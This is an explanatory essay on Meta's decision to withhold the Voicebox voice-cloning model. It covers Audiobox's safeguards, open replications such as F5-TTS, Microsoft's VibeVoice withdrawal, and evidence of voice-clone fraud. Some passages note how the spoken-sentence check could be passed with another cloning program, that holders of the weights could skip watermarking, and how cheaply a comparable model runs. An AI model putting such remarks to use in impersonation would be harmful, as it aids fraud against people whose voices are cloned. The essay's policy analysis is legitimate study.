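Meta appears never to have released Voicebox's weights. It offered selected researchers a successor, Audiobox, and let the public try it on a website that has since closed. Other developers built on the published method, and by October 2024 anyone could download a model that cloned voices about as well as Voicebox. Withholding Voicebox therefore delayed public access to cloning of that quality by 16 months at most. No available data show whether the delay prevented any fraud.

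### Audiobox and its safeguards

Meta announced Audiobox on 30 November 2023, less than six months after Voicebox. *Audiobox* (Vyas, Shi and colleagues, 2023) calls the model "the successor to Voicebox". It would have been more useful to an impersonator. Voicebox copied voice and mood together from one sample, while Audiobox users could supply a calm recording and add a written instruction such as "speaks sadly and slowly". Audiobox also imitated voices more closely, with a reported speaker similarity of 0.745 on LibriSpeech audiobooks, where Voicebox had scored 0.662 against untouched recordings. It did less well on recorded telephone conversations, with a similarity of 0.610 and a word error rate of 12.6%, compared with an error rate of 4.8% on audiobooks, although speech recognizers also make more mistakes on real conversation.

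Meta opened access to Audiobox in stages. It offered the model under a research-only licence to a "hand-selected" group of researchers and institutions with a record in speech research. On 11 December it published the paper and opened a public demonstration. It also invited applications for up to ten grants of up to $50,000 each, according to Maginative's *Meta Launches Audiobox Demo Website and Announces Grant Program*. The grants included access to the model and were for work on safety, fairness and ethics.

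Visitors to the Voicebox page could only listen to Meta's samples, but the Audiobox site let them clone a voice. To add a voice, they had to read aloud a sentence shown on the site, within 50 seconds according to Maginative. The sentence changed at short intervals, so an old recording of someone else would almost never contain the right words. Someone with another cloning program might still pass the check by typing in the sentence and playing the result, but would have little need for Audiobox.

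The second safeguard was a watermark. Vyas and colleagues applied a watermarking system from another Meta project to Audiobox's output and tested whether a detector could still find the watermark in altered audio. They tried eleven alterations, including filtering, added noise, echo, and changes of volume and speed. The detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of unmarked clips. It missed at most 0.3% of marked clips, with the highest rate occurring when the audio was slowed down.

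These rates are far better than those of the Voicebox classifier in its harder test. If the platform in the earlier example checked 10,000 clips, including 100 fakes that all carried the watermark, the detector would find nearly all the fakes and wrongly flag about 10 of the 9,900 real clips. About 91% of the flagged clips would be fake, compared with about 7% for the classifier. But the detector would miss every fake made with a program that adds no watermark. The test also used only ordinary kinds of audio editing, and a forger trying to destroy the watermark could use other methods.

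Meta said the model and the demonstration both added the watermark automatically. But someone with the weights and code could probably have skipped the separate program that produced the watermark, which is a good reason to restrict the licence.

The demonstration is no longer available. Meta added a note to that effect, dated February 2026, and gave no reason.

### From the published method to open weights

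Programmers began copying Voicebox at once. Speechify, a company that sells text-to-speech software, created a repository called *Meta-voicebox* on the day of the announcement. It was little more than a placeholder when it was last changed three days later. All five items on its to-do list, including the training script and text-to-speech, were still open.

A grant-funded project, *Voicebox - Pytorch*, got further. Its training code worked, and one contributor showed that the system could generate speech when another model, SPEAR-TTS, processed the text. The project did not offer trained weights. Render-AI-Team's *Unofficial implementation of Voicebox* used that project's code to train a small version that could edit recordings. In one sample, it replaced the President with the Prime Minister in a sentence containing the words "the President is traveling". This version was incomplete because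 the team had not trained a duration model. Anyone who wanted a full equivalent still had to collect tens of thousands of hours of speech and pay for the training.

Microsoft researchers simplified the method a year after Meta's announcement, in *E2 TTS* (Eskimez, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They kept the infilling task and flow matching but removed Voicebox's duration model and the labels that specify which sound belongs in each frame. Their model receives only the letters of the text, padded with filler symbols to the length of the spectrogram, and must infer when to say each word. They report results comparable to Voicebox's or better.

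In October 2024, a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University released an open-weight model of this kind. In *F5-TTS*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) credit the infilling task to Voicebox and an earlier system from 2022. They hid 70 to 100% of each recording during training, as Meta had, and took other training settings from Meta's paper. When they rebuilt Microsoft's E2 TTS at a small scale, it got more than half of the text wrong on 7% of their Mandarin test sentences, however long they trained it. F5-TTS follows the text more reliably because it passes the text through a small separate network before combining it with the audio.

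F5-TTS has no duration model, so it sets the length of new speech in proportion to the number of characters in the text. If the sample lasts 6 seconds and its transcript has 90 characters, a new sentence of 45 characters gets 3 seconds.

Chen and colleagues also found a way to improve the generation step without retraining. Voicebox's method moves from noise at *t* = 0 to speech at *t* = 1, and the usual practice is to take equal steps. They argue that the early steps settle which words go where and the later ones add detail, so they take smaller steps at the start. At their default setting, a program that is a fraction *u* of the way through its steps has reached

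*t* = 1 − cos(π*u*/2).

Halfway through, *u* = 0.5 and *t* is about 0.29, so half the steps cover the first 29% of the path. *Towards Flow-Matching-based TTS without Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) proposes refining the method further by building the effect of guidance into the training of models like F5-TTS, so the network would not have to run twice at every step.

The scores below come from Chen and colleagues. They tested F5-TTS and CosyVoice, another open model, on recordings of 4 to 10 seconds. They took Voicebox's scores from earlier work that used a different selection of LibriSpeech, so each model's scores are best compared with those of the real recordings in its own test.

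| | Date | Word error rate | Real recordings | Speaker similarity | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | June 2023 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.662 | 0.754 |
| CosyVoice | July 2024 | 3.59% | 2.23% | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| F5-TTS | October 2024 | 2.42% | 2.23% | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Relative to real speech, F5-TTS was slightly less intelligible than Voicebox but came closer in similarity to the speaker. Its advantage in similarity is uncertain, because on another selection of 40 recordings Voicebox scored 0.64 and the real recordings scored 0.68, a gap about as small as F5-TTS's. The two models seem roughly equal. In a listening test on other English recordings, F5-TTS scored 3.89 for likeness to the speaker and real recordings scored 3.91.

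F5-TTS was also cheap to train and can run on a gaming graphics card. The final training run took just over a week on eight A100 data-centre chips. That is at least 1,344 chip-hours, or about $2,700 at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, not counting salaries and failed experiments. On an RTX 3090, one such gaming card, the model generates ten seconds of speech in about 3 seconds, or 1.5 seconds at a faster setting with little loss of quality.

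The ethics statement in the F5-TTS paper mentions the risk of "spoofing voice identification" and calls watermarks and a detection model "imperative". The team released the weights anyway, so these safeguards depend on whoever uses the model. As with Voicebox, users still cannot finely control emotion.

### Was withholding Voicebox futile?

This history supports the objection that withholding a model is pointless because someone else will soon release an equivalent. Meta kept Voicebox's weights, but a university laboratory and its partners matched the model for the price of a used car. People who wanted to clone voices for fraud did not have to wait for that, since YourTTS and Tortoise were already available in June 2023.

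Even if others later release an equivalent model, withholding one gives people time to prepare. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, families can agree on a password, and researchers can improve detectors. Withholding a model is also reversible, unlike publishing its weights. If F5-TTS was the first open model to match Voicebox, the delay was about 16 months. Judged by similarity to the speaker, which may matter most to an impersonator, CosyVoice had arguably caught up after 13 months. Other open models may have done so sooner, so these figures are upper limits.

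Meta probably shortened the delay by publishing the paper. The F5-TTS team took the training task and several exact settings from it, and E2 TTS, the model they were improving, also started from Voicebox. Meta could have withheld the method as well as the weights, but it is hard to say how much longer other developers would then have taken, because the infilling task and flow matching both dated from 2022 and later systems reached high quality with other methods. The paper also helped people working on defences, who could study its classifier.

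The release dates show that Meta delayed access to a capability, but the value of that delay is a matter of judgement. Evidence that it reduced harm would have to come from data on actual frauds, which do not appear to exist. Investigators would need to identify the program behind each cloned voice, then see whether cases rose once models as good as Voicebox became freely available. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the effect of those models from that of commercial cloning services, which improved over the same months.

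### What other developers did

Microsoft had withheld VALL-E before Meta withheld Voicebox, so Le and colleagues could not include VALL-E in their listening tests and could compare the two models only on automatic scores. In March 2024, OpenAI described Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI was less restrictive than Meta in that it let a small group of partners use the model, but more restrictive in that it did not publish a technical paper that others could build from.

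Microsoft later tried open release and partly reversed it. On 25 August 2025 it released VibeVoice, a model for long recordings with several speakers. On 5 September Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. It did not say what they had done. The largest version, with about 7 billion parameters, had disappeared from the download site Hugging Face on 4 September, according to the description of a backup package on PyPI (2025), a library of Python software.

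The withdrawal achieved little. The backup's maker had copied the code about two days before the deletion, had also saved the models, and put everything back online. A version of the large model was still available in August 2026 on the Hugging Face page *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which advertises up to 45 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Microsoft's own collection, *VibeVoice*, still included a smaller version in 2026.

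Microsoft was more cautious with its next model in the series, released in December 2025. Users of the earlier models could supply a recording of any voice. The new one came with a set of voices already converted into the numerical form the model uses, and anyone who wanted a different voice had to contact the team. Microsoft (2025) cited the risk of deepfakes and speed as its reasons. It published the weights but left out the component that turns a recording into a voice, a middle course that Meta did not try with Voicebox. How well this works depends on how hard it is for outsiders to rebuild that component.

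In 2026, a person with a gaming computer and a few seconds of clear audio can download a model and make a convincing voice clone in English or Chinese, without anyone checking that the speaker consented. Longer conversations between several cloned speakers are also possible.

### Evidence of harm

Cloned voices can deceive people in laboratory tests. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that participants judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or generated, participants recognized the generated ones only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They knew that some of the voices were fake, and someone who gets an unexpected call from what sounds like a frightened relative would presumably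 do worse without that warning.

Studies of whether cloned voices deceive listeners do not measure financial losses, and official fraud figures do not show how much money is lost to cloned voices. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024. That total includes scams that used fake emails, text messages and calls in the scammer's own voice, and it omits losses that victims never reported. It does show that impersonation is a large criminal business in which a good voice clone would be useful.

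Other official statements are warnings based on particular cases. In May 2025 the FBI reported that people had been impersonating senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages to get into the accounts of other officials and their contacts. This confirms that criminals use the technology against real targets, as the Arizona kidnapping call had suggested two years earlier. The FBI did not say how many victims there were or how much they lost. Microsoft's statement about VibeVoice is even weaker evidence, because the company confirmed misuse without describing it. Meta's concern about impersonation in 2023 was well founded, but nobody has measured the damage well enough to say how much a freely available Voicebox would have added.

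### Meta's own voice features in 2026

Meta now offers voice cloning to the public. Its translation tool dubs reels, the short videos on Facebook and Instagram, into another language in the creator's own voice, and can alter the mouth movements to match. Meta expanded access to the tool on 19 August 2025, first between English and Spanish (Meta, 2025), and added Hindi and Portuguese in October. The tool is free for all public Instagram accounts and for Facebook creators with at least 1,000 followers, in countries where Meta AI is available. Instagram added more translations in July 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Reels adds more AI translations*). Meta has not said whether the tool uses any of Voicebox's technology.

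The creator has to turn the feature on, can ask to review a translation before it appears, and can remove it later. Every translated reel is labeled as translated by Meta AI, according to another post by Meta (2025). The most effective protection may be that the tool only repeats in another language what the person said in the video, whereas a Voicebox user could type any sentence for the cloned voice to read. A fraudster therefore cannot use the tool to fake a request for money in a stranger's voice.

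On Facebook the tool handles reels with two speakers, but Meta describes no step in which the second speaker agrees to have their voice imitated. The announcement mentions a notice to viewers but no audio watermark, so sound copied out of the app might carry no sign of its origin.

As Meta has described it, the company's newest voice product avoids cloning. On 5 November 2026 Meta began adding spoken conversation to the app for Muse, its AI assistant, starting in the United States. Its announcement, *Give Your Muse a Voice* (WebWire), says users can choose from "hundreds of voices", including a New Yorker and a pirate. It does not mention any safeguards or any way for users to add a voice of their own. Meta offered the new voices only through its own products, although three months earlier it had published the weights of a smaller Muse model for coding and document analysis, which Hugging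 Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) welcomed as a return to open source.
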